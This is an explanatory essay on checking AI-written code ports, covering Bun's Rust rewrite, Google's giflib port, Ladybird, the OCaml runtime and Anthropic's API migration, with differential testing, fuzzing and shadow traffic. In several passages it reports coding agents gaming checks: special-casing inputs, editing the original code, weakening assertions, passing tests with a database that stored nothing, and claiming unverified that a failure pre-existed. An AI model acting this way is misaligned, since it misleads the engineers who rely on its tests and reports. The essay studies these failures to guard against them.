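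A test would have caught the extra letter only if it had opened an interactive menu with links switched on and compared the exact characters. A simpler check is to give every function that fills in a template a value containing the template's own symbols, here `<r>` and a backslash. Confusing the template with the value only spoiled the display in Bun, but the same mistake causes serious security holes when the template is a database query.

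Performing the same action in both versions of Bun and comparing the results would have revealed all three regressions. According to michaellady (2026) in *Lessons learned*, the port's test workflow never did this. It relied only on the existing tests, so it missed differences that they didn't check for. The team has since made such comparisons when porting TypeScript's type checker. The new checker passes all 51,210 conformance tests, but Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that such tests "aren't enough" for a project that complex. The team therefore also compared the new checker's error messages with the original's on 72 real projects.

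### The count of 19 known regressions

On 8 July 2026, Sumner reported 19 known regressions from the port, all of them fixed. That count includes only the regressions somebody noticed, so it depends on how many people were running the port and what they were doing with it.

At the time, the Rust version of Bun was available only as a "canary", a preview that users install deliberately. Prisma was running customers' programs on it, and Claude Code had used it since 17 June. Willison (2026) concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. Nearly all of those devices were running Claude Code, though, so they mostly used the same parts of Bun.

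Suppose a regression affects one in every 1,000 programs and anyone affected reports it. If people have tried 100 different programs on the port, the probability that nobody has found the regression is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With 1,000 programs it is 37%, and with 5,000 it is below 1%. Running the same program on more machines makes little difference unless the fault depends on the machine.

The published regressions are consistent with this. They affected a development server for React projects, the handling of damaged text files, and a menu for updating packages, none of which is central to a coding agent. Early users or the team noticed at least two of them quickly, although the suite had just passed on six platforms. Sumner's GitHub references for the assertion and the colour markers are 30,678 and 30,693. Both are lower than the number of a report opened on 15 May, the day after the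 merge (30,719), so both problems were on record by then.

Sumner promised in June to ship the stable release on 7 July, but version 1.4.0 came out on 20 August. Piirainen, who collected the announcements in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, calls the gap before it the longest between stable releases since 2022. People who simply install the current version did not begin to run the port until that release.

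### Regressions reported after the release

Fifteen days later, version 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues. In his notes, Jarred labels 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. Six concern networking, four concern building programs, four concern other functions that imitate Node.js, and one concerns arrays. Some would have been hard for affected users to miss. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out early, and some Macs could no longer find servers whose names came from a company VPN.

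Two of the 15 defects don't change a program's results. In one, Bun opened a new secure connection for every request instead of reusing the old one. In the other, it left unused code in bundles, making them larger. A test that compared only program output would have passed in both cases.

Adding these 15 to the earlier 19 would be wrong because the notes don't identify which came from the port, and 1.4.0 also contained many new features and fixes. In one of the regressions, converting a self-containing array to text caused an error. JavaScriptCore, the C++ engine that runs JavaScript inside Bun, handles that conversion, and the port did not translate that engine.

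The team could settle most of these cases by running each failing example on the builds from just before and just after the merge. If the example works on the Zig build and fails on the Rust one, the port caused the failure. The comparison is easy to set up because the port reached the main branch as a single commit.

In later releases, it is still hard to tell whether the port caused a defect. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 describe two regressions, both introduced in 1.4.1 rather than by the port itself. The notes also say that `bun install` could stop with the message "range end index out of range" when a stored package name didn't match its recorded hash, a short number computed from the name. That message comes from a Rust bounds check, which the Zig releases for macOS and Linux lacked, so the fault may be new, or it may be an old one that became visible only after the port.

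More varied programs have moved to the port since then. In October Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, announced that Trigger.dev, a company that runs background tasks for its customers, had put both their code and its own on Bun 1.4.4. In November エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's migration log, reported four breakages in moving two small tools from 1.3.14 to 1.4.4:

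- the method `res.writeHeader()` no longer existed
- reading from a paused stream returned one piece of data where it used to return everything waiting
- a type for C strings had become plain text and lost its pointer
- a configuration file that Bun used to accept now caused a syntax error

The log presents all four as outdated habits in the user's own code. It includes instructions for rewriting the lines and a reference to an official list of breaking changes. A change the team intended isn't a regression, but it still breaks the user's program, so two honest people could count different numbers of regressions in the same release.

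### Sorting the mistakes by type

According to michaellady, Bun's agents compared the two versions of the code before the merge and wrote up 26 differences in behaviour, rating 4 as high severity, 11 as medium and 11 as low.

One of the four serious differences was a memory leak in the handling of web requests and responses. The port manually reused the memory that held their contents without first running Rust's automatic cleanup code, so Bun leaked a little memory each time it discarded a request. The same automatic cleanup had fixed several of Bun's old leaks.

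michaellady also sorted the 22 commits that followed the merge within about two days:

| Type of change | Commits |
|---|---|
| Housekeeping, such as formatting and documentation | 15 |
| Defect of a type that the audit had not flagged | 3 |
| Defect of a type that the audit had flagged, in a place it missed | 1 |
| Defect in a feature with a gap in its tests | 1 |
| Repairs after a security review with 36 findings | 1 |
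| Support for Android | 1 |

Three of the defects were of unflagged types: a mishandled slash in import paths, a JSON reader that rejected certain characters too early, and an unfinished renaming. The one defect of a flagged type was a missing reference count. Bun counts how many parts of the program are using an object and frees it when the count reaches zero, so it can free an object too soon if one of those uses isn't counted. Here, the missing count crashed worker threads as they shut down.

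Five defects are too few to establish which types are most common, and michaellady classified them mainly by their titles. Still, three of the five were of types nobody had thought to list. Searching for defects based on known differences between the two languages is worth doing, but it can't replace running both programs.

### Unsafe code and what tests can see

Memory faults are particularly hard to find with ordinary tests because a program can contain one and still print the right answer. When a program frees a block of memory, the old contents usually stay there until something else uses the block. If the program reads the block immediately afterwards, it usually gets the correct text and the test passes. The output is wrong only if another part of the program has overwritten the block first and the changed bytes affect the result. This is much more likely on a busy server than in a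 short test.

The port's exposure to such faults depends on how much unsafe code it contains. In July Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of the keyword `unsafe`, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines (3.5%). Most unsafe blocks (78%) are a single line, which typically handles a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. He expects the number to fall as the team rewrites the code in more idiomatic Rust, but not to reach zero, because Bun will keep using C and C++ libraries.

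Piirainen argues that so many unsafe blocks suggest the port did not deliver the memory safety that motivated it. Several commenters in tuananh's thread reply that Zig has no equivalent marker, so a memory fault in the old code could be almost anywhere, while the Rust code at least marks the places to inspect. One commenter, who was converting several large C and C++ programs to Rust, says a direct port always starts out full of unsafe code because the original never followed Rust's ownership rules.

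This is a good defence of the port as a starting point. But another commenter, who has done paid work for the rival runtime Deno, points out that Deno also depends on a C++ engine and has worked hard to keep unsafe code out of the interfaces that the rest of the program uses. Some of the unsafe code in Bun therefore comes from translating it mechanically.

Translation can also create undefined behaviour that the original did not have. This happened in the 23 places where the compiled program used an old value. The agents had turned ordinary Zig pointers into exclusive references, which require that nothing else access the same data while they are in use. Ordinary Zig pointers have no such requirement, and Bun's code did not meet it.

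The 4% figure also understates how much of the program is exposed to memory faults, because safe code calls functions that contain unsafe code. Rust programmers call such a function "sound" if calling it from safe code can never cause undefined behaviour. One unsound function can cause a memory fault anywhere in the other 96% of the program, and the compiler will not report an error.

### Miri and the report filed after the merge

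The tool Miri detects undefined behaviour in Rust by interpreting an intermediate form of the code one step at a time, rather than running the compiled program. It records information that a processor would not, such as which block of memory each pointer came from and whether the program has freed that block. Before each access, Miri checks these records and stops with an error if the access breaks a rule. It therefore finds a use after free even when the old contents are still in place and the output would have been right.

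On 15 May, the day after the merge, a user opened a report saying that Bun's code "fails even the most basic miri checks". The example was `PathString`, a small type that Bun uses to hold file paths. A program could misuse it like this:

```
let name = String::from("prices.txt");
let path = PathString::init(name.as_bytes());
drop(name);      // frees the text
path.slice();    // reads the text anyway
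```

None of these lines contains `unsafe`, so the compiler should have rejected the last one. It accepted the code because `init` used an unsafe conversion that declared the text valid for the whole life of the program, so the compiler did not track that `path` depended on `name`. Miri reported a dangling reference, which is a reference to memory the program has already freed.

The report proved that `PathString::init` was unsound, but not that any of Bun's own calls to it freed the text too early. The danger was probably not new, since Zig does not track how long the text behind a pointer stays valid. But the Rust version came with a guarantee that the Zig version never had, because programmers are entitled to assume that no call to a safe Rust function can corrupt memory.

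The maintainers could have tied each `PathString` to the lifetime of its text, and the compiler would then have rejected the example. A commenter on Lobsters regards this as something a beginner learns on the first day, but it would have meant working the lifetime through about 70 places that call `init`. The maintainers instead marked `init` as unsafe and documented that the text must outlive the path. The function is now correctly labelled and its callers are easy to find, but somebody still has to check each caller because the compiler will not detect a wrong one.

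By July the team was running Miri automatically on what Sumner calls a growing part of the code. Miri can't cover all of Bun because it checks only the code that a test runs, is far slower than normal execution, and generally can't run code in C or C++ libraries. Much of Bun's unsafe code exists to call such libraries. For that code the team relies on memory-error detectors that work on the compiled program, as it did before the port.

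Some memory faults have reached users since the release. Version 1.4.1 fixed a crash that occurred when a JavaScript program shrank a buffer while Bun was compressing it or using it in a file operation. A very similar buffer bug was among Sumner's reasons for leaving Zig. Rust's ownership rules can't prevent this kind of fault by themselves, because JavaScriptCore owns the buffer and the Rust compiler can't determine when JavaScript code will resize it.

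## Running the original and the port side by side

A team that still has the original can run it and the port on the same input and compare the results, which testers call differential testing. The original supplies the expected answer for any input, so the team can check millions of cases that no test covers without writing the answers down. The shop's two tests missed port C's overcharging, but a script that runs port C and the original on every weight from 0 to 40 kg finds all eight differences, from 12 to 19 kg.

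### From an input to a verdict

Suppose the shop's full program takes an order of several parcels and prints a receipt. A test harness, meaning a program that runs other programs and checks them, would compare two versions of it like this:

1. Generate an order, for example 64 parcels with random weights.
2. Run the original and the port on it, starting from the same files and settings.
3. Normalise the two receipts by removing whatever may legitimately differ, such as the time of printing.
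4. Compare the rest.
5. If the receipts differ, shrink the order to the smallest one that still shows the difference.
6. Decide which version is wrong.

Normalising can hide mistakes if it removes too much. A harness that sorts every list before comparing will pass a port that prints the parcels in the wrong order. It is safer to remove the cause of the variation, for example by giving both versions the same clock and random numbers. Memory addresses are harder to control, so a harness can replace each distinct address with a number, in order of appearance. The comparison then ignores the addresses but still shows whether two entries refer to the same object.

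Shrinking saves a person from reading 64 lines to find one wrong price. Suppose only one parcel in the order, at 17 kg, is in the range where port C overcharges. The harness drops half of the parcels and reruns both versions. If the receipts still differ, it keeps the smaller order; otherwise it continues with the half it dropped. After six halvings, only the 17 kg parcel is left. The harness then lowers the weight until the difference disappears, at 11 kg. The smallest failing order is therefore a single 12 kg parcel, and 12 is the number the agent got wrong.

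The last step, deciding which output is correct, is the hardest to automate. *How to make GIFs* (2021) describes a tool that generates valid image files from a description of the GIF format. One of them, an animation of six black rectangles, appeared as a large black rectangle in Safari, a small one in Firefox and white space in Chrome. If the format defines how the file should look, at most one browser is right, but comparing the three pictures doesn't show which.

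### Where the inputs come from

Random inputs work well for testing the shop because almost any list of weights is a valid order. But a GIF file must start with the letters "GIF", and random bytes almost never do.

Coverage-guided fuzzing gets past such checks. The fuzzer starts from a few example files, changes some bytes at random and records which branches of the program each changed file reaches. When a file reaches a new branch, the fuzzer saves it to change again later. If the program checks the three letters one at a time, the fuzzer can find and save a file that starts with "G" and then look for the "I", which takes about 256 guesses per letter. After hours of this, the fuzzer reaches features deep inside the program.

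When testing a port, the fuzzer should record branches in both versions. Suppose an agent left out the code for interlaced GIFs, which store their rows out of order. An interlaced file then reaches no new branch in the port, so a fuzzer that records only the port's branches may discard it. The original has a branch for interlaced files, so recording both versions gives the fuzzer a reason to keep the file.

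Coverage helps less in finding exact limits. Parcels of 3 kg and 25 kg already reach both branches of the shipping function, so the fuzzer gains no coverage by trying 20 kg. Many fuzzers therefore also record the numbers a program compares its input with, and try values close to them.

Google used both real and machine-generated inputs to test its Rust port of giflib, a C library for reading GIFs. The library dates from 1989 and is now in browsers, phones and game consoles, according to GIFLIB, the project that maintains it. *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how Google used AI to help with the port, which was meant to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities. Google's Gemini model translated about 3,000 lines of C, and engineers corrected its handling of ownership and lifetimes, especially where Rust and C code exchange pointers. The team then decoded more than 30 million real GIFs to check that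 the two versions' output matched bit for bit. It also ran a fuzzer for six days, testing 200 million inputs. These figures come from the news report *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026).

If the finished port matched on all 30 million files, and those were a random sample of the GIFs that Google handles, then with 95% confidence fewer than one in ten million such GIFs would come out differently. That is much stronger evidence about ordinary use than any test suite gives, but it is weak evidence about files that attackers construct to break the decoder, because ordinary users almost never produce them.

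何 reports that the fuzzing exposed two faults in the C original. One was an edge case in the code for LZW, the compression method that GIFs use. The other, introduced by an earlier patch, was a write past the end of a block of memory. According to INCIBE's public record of the second fault, *CVE-2026-26740* (2026), a function overwrote an existing block of settings without checking the block's size. The function belongs to the part of giflib that prepares GIFs for writing, so decoding any number of real files would not normally call it.

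Outside researchers later reported the bad write as a vulnerability. By then Google was running the Rust version in production, so it was unaffected. Other users of the C library had to wait for a fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* lists version 6.1.3 as fixed and the older versions in three Debian releases as vulnerable. A team that finds a fault in a shared library by porting it should therefore also report the fault to the library's maintainers.

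The LZW edge case requires a decision about how the port should behave. Safe Rust prevents the bad write however the agent translates the code, but a faithful translation would still reproduce any mistake in decompression. The source does not say which behaviour Google chose.

### Comparing intermediate results

Two versions of a program can produce the same result in different ways. Suppose a port of a JavaScript engine groups subtractions from the right instead of the left. It would read `10 - 4 - 0` as `10 - (4 - 0)` and still return 6. A test that compared only results would pass on this input, although the port would get `10 - 4 - 1` wrong. Comparing how the two versions group the numbers would reveal the mistake on either input.

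The port of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, a new web browser, relied on running the original and the port side by side. Willison (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, quotes the announcement by project leader Andreas Kling. Kling ported the stages that prepare a JavaScript program for running. These stages split the text into words and symbols, arrange them in a syntax tree that shows how they group, and turn the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the engine carries out. Kling decided what to port and in what order, and directed the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts. The port took two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust.

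From the start, Kling required the Rust and C++ versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. He reports that every syntax tree and all the bytecode matched, with no regressions. Part of the input came from test262, the official JavaScript conformance suite, which covers parsing and bytecode generation extensively.

Matching bytecode is unusually strong evidence that the port preserves behaviour. The part of the engine that executes bytecode was not ported, so the same bytecode produces the same behaviour. Comparing a function's bytecode therefore covers every input the function could receive, while testing its result covers only the inputs in the test. The comparison is still limited to the JavaScript programs that the team compiled.

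Kling required strict equivalence, so if the C++ parser accepted some invalid JavaScript, the Rust parser had to accept it too. The method also requires both versions to use the same internal format, so it suits a mechanical port much better than a redesign.

Christopher Chedeau (vjeux) used intermediate results to compare a program that depends on chance with its port. The program, Pokémon Showdown, is an open-source Pokémon battle simulator written in JavaScript. Chedeau wanted to train an AI player on it but found it too slow, so he had Claude port it to Rust, which took four weeks and produced about 100,000 lines.

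A battle in the simulator depends on the teams, the players' choices and a stream of random numbers, which decide, for example, whether an attack hits. The program calculates the stream from one starting number, called a seed. If both versions are given the same seed, teams and choices, every turn should go the same way.

Chedeau had Claude write a script that printed the actions in each turn and each step of the random number generator. If the port draws one random number too many while working out an attack, every later event uses the wrong number, but the battle may look normal for several turns and may even end with the same winner. The two versions' printed steps differ from the extra draw onwards, so the agent knows which turn to examine.

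The agent fixed all the differences in the first 100 battles, then in the first 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Most battles in each larger batch were new, so they served as held-out tests until the agent began using them for repairs. When Chedeau wrote his account, 80 of the first 2.4 million battles (about 0.003%) still went differently in the port than in the original. These might have anywhere from one to 80 causes. The figure also depends on how the harness generates battles, since a rare combination of moves may not come up even in 2.4 million.

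Chedeau had to watch how the agent removed differences. It sometimes added a special case to make one battle match, and sometimes wrote many tests without making them match the JavaScript. It would also change the original code when that looked like a solution. Changing the original can remove a mismatch without fixing the port, so a team should compare the port with a released copy of the original that the agents cannot edit.

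### How known bugs affect the comparison

When the original decides what is right, port A's overcharge at 20 kg goes unnoticed and port B's correct price counts as an error.

Both problems came up in a small port of Linux code. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification used language models to rewrite, in Rust, the parser that reads a USB camera's description of its video formats. The team copied the C code out of Linux unchanged so it could run as an ordinary library. A coverage-guided fuzzer then gave each input to both versions and compared their results field by field.

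The team traced one difference to the calculation of the memory buffer size for a video frame. The C code multiplies the bits per pixel by the width and the height, then divides by 8. It uses 32-bit signed integers, so the product can overflow. Standard C leaves the result of an overflow undefined, but Linux is compiled with an option that makes the number wrap around. The team had compiled its copy without that option, so the compiler optimised the calculation differently and the original code behaved differently in the test than it does in Linux. When the team recompiled the C code with Linux's options, the difference disappeared.

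The two versions eventually agreed on all 54,019 inputs in a run that covered 93% of the possible jumps between pieces of code. But both miscalculate the buffer size for very large frames. A frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels with 32 bits each takes 2³² bits, which wraps around to 0, so both versions would record a buffer of 0 bytes instead of 536,870,912. Klaus found that this could not corrupt memory, although a zero size makes the video setup fail.

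The team found this inherited defect because somebody looked at the value itself. Further comparison would not have exposed it. When the team offered Linux's maintainers a fix, it learned that another developer had reported the same bug ten days earlier. Testing both versions for recently reported bugs can therefore find faults that the fuzzer cannot.

When the port seems wrong on an input, a team can check the original for undefined behaviour by compiling it with two different optimisation settings and running both builds on that input. If the builds disagree, the original may have no defined answer there, and the team should apply its rule for such inputs instead of treating the difference as a bug in the port. Agreement is weaker evidence that the behaviour is defined, because both builds may treat an undefined operation the same way.

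Programs that do several things at once can also give different results for the same input, even without a bug, because the result may depend on which part runs first. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a research tool, still under development, for checking whether concurrent C code and its Rust translation are equivalent. For now, a harness usually has to force both versions to run in the same order, or accept any result that some permitted order could produce.

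A memory fault often leaves the output unchanged, so the original also needs to run under a memory-error detector during the comparison. To check that its harness would notice such a fault, Klaus's team reintroduced an already fixed Linux security hole into both versions. On the same input, the C version wrote past the end of a block of memory and the detector reported it, while the Rust version stopped with an error. An old, well-understood bug is useful for this check because the team knows what the harness should find.

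### Listing the expected differences

A team that wants some bugs fixed can give the harness an expected-difference list, which records where the port should differ from the original and why. If the shop's program looks prices up in a table that ends at 100 kg, its list might begin like this:

| Input | Original gives | Port must give | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 20 kg | 9 euros | 5 euros | the price list charges 5 euros up to 20 kg |
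| over 100 kg | undefined | the error "too heavy" | the original reads past the end of its table |

The harness still tests these inputs, but it checks the port against the third column instead of the original. Port B now passes, while Port A fails at 20 kg because it still has the bug the team wanted to fix.

A carelessly written entry can hide a regression. Here are three ways to write the entry for 20 kg, with the results for port B, port C and a port that charges 50 euros at 20 kg but matches the original everywhere else:

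| Entry | Port B | Port C | 50 euros at 20 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 20 kg, the port must charge 5 euros | passes | fails from 12 to 20 kg | fails |
| at 20 kg, accept any difference | passes | fails from 12 to 19 kg | passes |
| at any weight, accept a difference of 4 euros | passes | passes | fails |

The last entry covers all of port C's mistakes, because port C overcharges customers by 4 euros, the same amount as the known bug. The entry may still look reasonable to a reviewer, since it gives the correct amount for the bug. An entry should therefore specify both the inputs and the result that the port must give.

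It also helps to count how often the harness uses each entry. For weights from 0 to 40 kg, it uses the 4-euro entry to excuse one difference in port B and eight in port C. If a known bug seems to affect eight times as many inputs as before, it is worth checking again, even if every difference fits the entry.

The harness also has to apply the list of known bugs while it shrinks an input. For example, a port might correct the original's wrong price at 20 kg but get the 15 kg price wrong. An order with both weights might shrink to the 20 kg parcel alone, and a reviewer would then dismiss the difference as the known bug and miss the error at 15 kg.

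The team can often avoid an entry in the list by fixing the bug in a separate copy of the original that only the harness uses. With "at most 20" in that copy, port B matches it at every weight and port A does not. Fixing the copy also keeps a memory fault in the original from repeatedly interrupting the fuzzer. The team has to write the fix in both the old language and the new one, so this method works best for small, well-understood bugs. The team still needs the list for other bugs. Klaus's team kept its record in the code, tagging and documenting every place where the Rust departed from the C.

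### Replacing one piece at a time

When a finished port behaves differently from the original, the cause could be anywhere in the program. The developer who ported the OCaml runtime reduced this problem by replacing one file at a time. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* describes a build in which each of the 71 C files had a switch to select the C or the Rust version. After translating a file, the agent switched the build to the Rust version, ran the full test suite on the mixed program and committed the result.

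If an OCaml program misbehaves months later, the developer can run it on the version from halfway through the port. If the result is correct, the cause is in the second half of the port; otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the responsible file among 71 in at most seven runs. Nobody can search the Bun port this finely, because it had no running program to test for its first few days.

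Testing after each file also caught mistakes while they were easier to find. The agent sometimes swapped two constants or started a numbered list of options from the wrong number. Such errors usually showed up quickly in the tests, although the agent could take a long time to locate them.

When one test caused a segmentation fault, meaning the program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to use, the agent went on porting other files. When the developer asked why, it said it had assumed, without checking, that the original crashed too. Similar things happened several times in long sessions, until the developer made the agent run the test suite on the C version, where every test passed. An agent that says a failure already existed should have to reproduce it in the original.

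The developer also compared the port with itself. The OCaml compiler built itself on the Rust runtime, and the new copy then built another. The two copies were identical. A runtime that occasionally corrupted data would be unlikely to pass this test, but one that made the same mistake every time could. Comparing the result with a compiler built on the C runtime would check for consistent mistakes as well.

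Sumner chose to port all of Bun at once because replacing it piece by piece would have required temporary code to connect the two languages, and he expected that code to cause trouble for some time. Chedeau also found it better to translate everything first and connect the parts at the end. The OCaml runtime was better suited to piece-by-piece replacement because Rust and C files can call each other fairly easily.

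Researchers are trying to automate the piecemeal approach. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's contribution to TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Intel's tool, IDEAS, translates one function, data structure or global variable at a time, grouping items only when they depend on each other in a circle. Ordinary software chooses what to translate next, and a language model writes the Rust. IDEAS then puts the new code into the C program behind a wrapper that accepts the old calls, and runs the tests on the mixed program. If a test fails, the model translates that piece again from scratch.

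The researchers tried IDEAS on 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, using expert-written tests that compare the C and Rust versions. GPT-5.4 produced 63 ports that passed all their tests when it worked without test results, and 70 when IDEAS gave it the results during translation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 73 to 75. Both are older models, and the projects are tiny compared with Bun. The tests also don't check what the ports do where the C program's behaviour is undefined.

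Many C projects have no tests that can run on a Rust version. Arvinte and Cornelius therefore had Claude Mythos Preview write comparison tests for 68 libraries. The agent saw only the C code, so it could not adapt the tests to a translation's mistakes. On average, its tests covered 88% of branches and cost about $13 per library. When IDEAS used them in place of the experts' tests, the translations were no worse. This makes differential testing affordable for small libraries without a good test suite, but Arvinte and Cornelius say that a codebase of millions of lines would need a reliable way to divide up the work.

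IDEAS translated about 112,000 lines of libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, into Rust using only the compiler's errors as feedback, without comparing the port's behaviour with the original's. The Rust compiled with no unsafe blocks, but the command `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. In one place the port compared the addresses of two values instead of their contents, so it always treated them as different. The model had also left some file operations as stubs. A developer working with an agent repaired these faults in eight hours, for about $6.50 in model costs. `git blame` then gave bit-exact results on Git's own repository, which is good evidence for that command but little evidence about the rest of the library.

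### Fuzzing only the new version

Bun's 100 billion parser fuzzing runs used only the new parsers. The fuzzing covers more than a dozen formats, including JavaScript, CSS, YAML and Markdown. The fuzzer automatically sends each bug it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix and a case that reproduces the bug. People then review the proposal.

A fuzzer that runs only one version can detect only failures that are recognisable without knowing the correct output, such as a crash, an endless loop or a memory error. It could test Port C on 100 billion parcels without reporting the pricing bug, because charging 9 euros instead of 5 doesn't crash anything. If Bun's old YAML parser read `010` as eight and the new one read it as ten, a crash fuzzer would miss the difference.

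Sumner published the code for four regressions. Only two of them, the odd byte in a text file and the full list of filenames, stopped the program, so a crash fuzzer could have found at most those two.

Crash fuzzing also misses some of the faults it is designed to find. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep, a system based on a language model, found 45. Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. This way of counting tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put it at about 60%. Even at 60%, each tool finds many bugs that the other misses, and Groß recommends using both. By July, Bun's team had run both fuzzing and eleven rounds of AI security review on its port. Both methods look for faults in the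 new code but don't check whether it behaves like the old code.

The team could use its fuzzing to compare the port with the original without repeating 100 billion runs. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves the inputs that reached new branches, usually a tiny fraction of the total. Running those saved files through both the last Zig release and the port, then comparing the parsed results, would check the port on its most varied inputs. The best time to do this is just after a merge, because every later fix and feature adds another difference to explain.

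## Comparing the two versions on live traffic

Every customer request to a running service can serve as a new test input. The team sends copies of these requests, called shadow traffic, to the port while the original keeps answering customers, then compares the two versions' results. A fuzzer produces stranger inputs, but real requests contain the combinations that customers depend on, in proportion to how often they use them.

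Anthropic relied on this method for its Messages API. A customer's program sends the service a conversation and some settings. The service checks the request, passes it to the model and returns the answer with a count of the tokens (pieces of words) that the customer pays for. According to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026. To reduce the processor time used by each request, the company had Claude port the service from Python to Rust. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) puts the reported saving at about 70%, which would let the same processors handle roughly three times as many requests.

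### A week to write and five months to check

Claude wrote the first version of the core request path, the code that takes a request from arrival to answer, in about a week. Verification took roughly twenty times as long, from April until September, when Anthropic moved public traffic to the Rust version.

Anthropic explains this by contrasting tasks that are hard to do but easy to check with tasks that are easier to do than to check. It puts sudoku in the first group, along with ports of large, well-tested programs such as Bun. A live service belongs in the second, because its users rely on quirks that no test covers and nobody can write down a complete definition of correct behaviour. The difference is a matter of degree, since more than a million assertions still missed at least 19 regressions in Bun. But the operator of a service has the advantage of seeing its requests, whereas Bun runs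 on other people's computers and its developers learn about a wrong result only if somebody reports it.

### How 98% and a quarter can both be true

In April the port passed about 98% of its tests, but it matched the Python service on only about a quarter of the production inputs that Anthropic compared.

A single common fault can leave a port with a high test pass rate but a low match rate on live traffic. For example, a shop might have 100 tests for its receipts, two of which check the line showing a customer's loyalty points. A port that omits this line passes the other 98 tests. If three quarters of the shop's customers have a loyalty card, only a quarter of real receipts match. Fixing that one line would bring both figures to 100%.

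Many small faults can together make most responses differ. A test usually checks one detail, while a comparison of whole responses fails if any detail differs. If a response has 69 independent details and the port gets each one right 98% of the time, all 69 are right in only about 25% of responses (0.98⁶⁹ ≈ 0.25). Real faults are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

Comparing whole responses can also flag differences that don't matter to customers. By default, Python's standard library for JSON, the text format that most web services use, writes the letter é as the six characters `\u00e9`. Rust's most popular JSON library writes the letter itself. A byte-for-byte comparison therefore reports a difference in every response that contains é, although any program that reads JSON properly gets the same text.

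It therefore doesn't follow that three quarters of Anthropic's customers would have received a broken service in April, or that 98% is the share who would have noticed nothing. To plan the remaining work, a team also needs to know how many separate causes are behind the mismatches and what share of traffic each one affects.

Tests can also differ from real use in ways that an agent can exploit. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. An agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the new version passed the tests but no longer stored data. The values in the benchmark followed a pattern, so the program calculated each one on request. Stoica and his colleagues use the term "model gap" for a difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in production. A copy of real traffic would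 have exposed the fault almost immediately, because customers store values that no formula predicts.

### From a live request to an approved fix

Anthropic could not simply send each request through two complete services. A language model usually words its answer differently each time it runs, so nearly every pair of answers would have differed even if the port were perfect. Running the model twice would also have doubled the most expensive part of the work. The comparison therefore went as follows:

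1. One model call supplies both versions, through a replay of its output. Any remaining difference comes from the code around the model, and the customer does not pay twice.
2. The system compares the two results and groups the differences, without anyone reading the customers' text.
3. Claude agents reproduce each mismatch and look for its cause.
4. An agent proposes a fix, and an engineer decides whether to accept it.
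5. The team checks the corrected port against traffic again.

A harness that records only where and how two responses differ can group the differences without showing anyone the text. Descriptions such as "the port left out the token count" or "the text is one character longer" are enough to count a fault. If the fault does not depend on the wording, an agent can reproduce it with an invented conversation, which the team can keep as a permanent test. Faults that depend on the wording are harder to reproduce. If the port mishandles one rare character, for example, the agent needs the record to include at least the character's type.

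Replaying the model's output can hide bugs in what the port sends to the model. Suppose the port drops the last message of a conversation before calling the model. In real use, the model would answer the wrong question. In the comparison, the port receives the replayed answer to the right question and returns it, so the two results match. The harness therefore also needs to compare what each version would have sent to the model.

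The copy must not affect the outside world, for example by charging a customer, sending an email or deleting a file. Anthropic's article links to GitHub's 2016 introduction of Scientist, a programming tool built on a similar idea. Scientist runs an old and a new piece of code on the same request, gives the user the old result, and records any difference. The approach works best for code that only reads data. For code that writes data, the harness has to intercept the write and compare what each version tried to store.

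Some behaviour also depends on a series of requests. For example, a service that allows each customer 1,000 requests a minute has to refuse the 1,001st. If the port receives only one request in a hundred, its count never reaches 1,000, so this comparison cannot check the limit. The team has to replay a customer's whole sequence of requests, in order and with the original timing, or test the limit separately.

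### Weakened assertions and a rejected fix

An audit of the port's tests found more than 100 weakened assertions. A weakened assertion still runs and counts as a pass, but it accepts results that it used to reject. For example, the shop's test at 15 kg might change from "the price is 5 euros" to "the price is more than 0". Port C, which charges 9 euros, would then pass. If any of the weakened assertions were already in Anthropic's suite in April, the 98% overstated how many of the original checks the port passed.

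Shadow traffic limits the harm agents can do by editing tests, because the expected results come from the Python service. But an agent can still weaken the comparison by adding a field it got wrong to the list of fields to ignore, so that list needs the same protection as the tests. A team can check both the tests and the comparison by corrupting one field in a correct response and running them on the result. If either still passes, it is too weak for that field.

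Engineers also rejected a fix that had made the two versions' outputs match. Somebody had to judge the code itself, because comparing outputs could not have ruled this fix out. An agent could make the outputs match by adding a special case for the one input that differed, as Chedeau's agent sometimes did. Checking fresh traffic would probably expose this, but not a fix that gives the right results with slow or insecure code. It would also miss a fix that gets its answers from the Python service, since the outputs would match on every request until somebody switched that service off.

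This makes the engineer's approval more than a formality, but the engineer still reviews only one small change at a time. They are much less likely to notice that fifty acceptable fixes have together turned a clear function into a list of special cases.

### What happens to faults in the Python service

Comparing the versions on live traffic, like any comparison with the original, shows a mismatch where the port has corrected a bug but not where it has reproduced one. An agent told to remove mismatches will put a corrected bug back unless the engineer recognises the mismatch as a correction.

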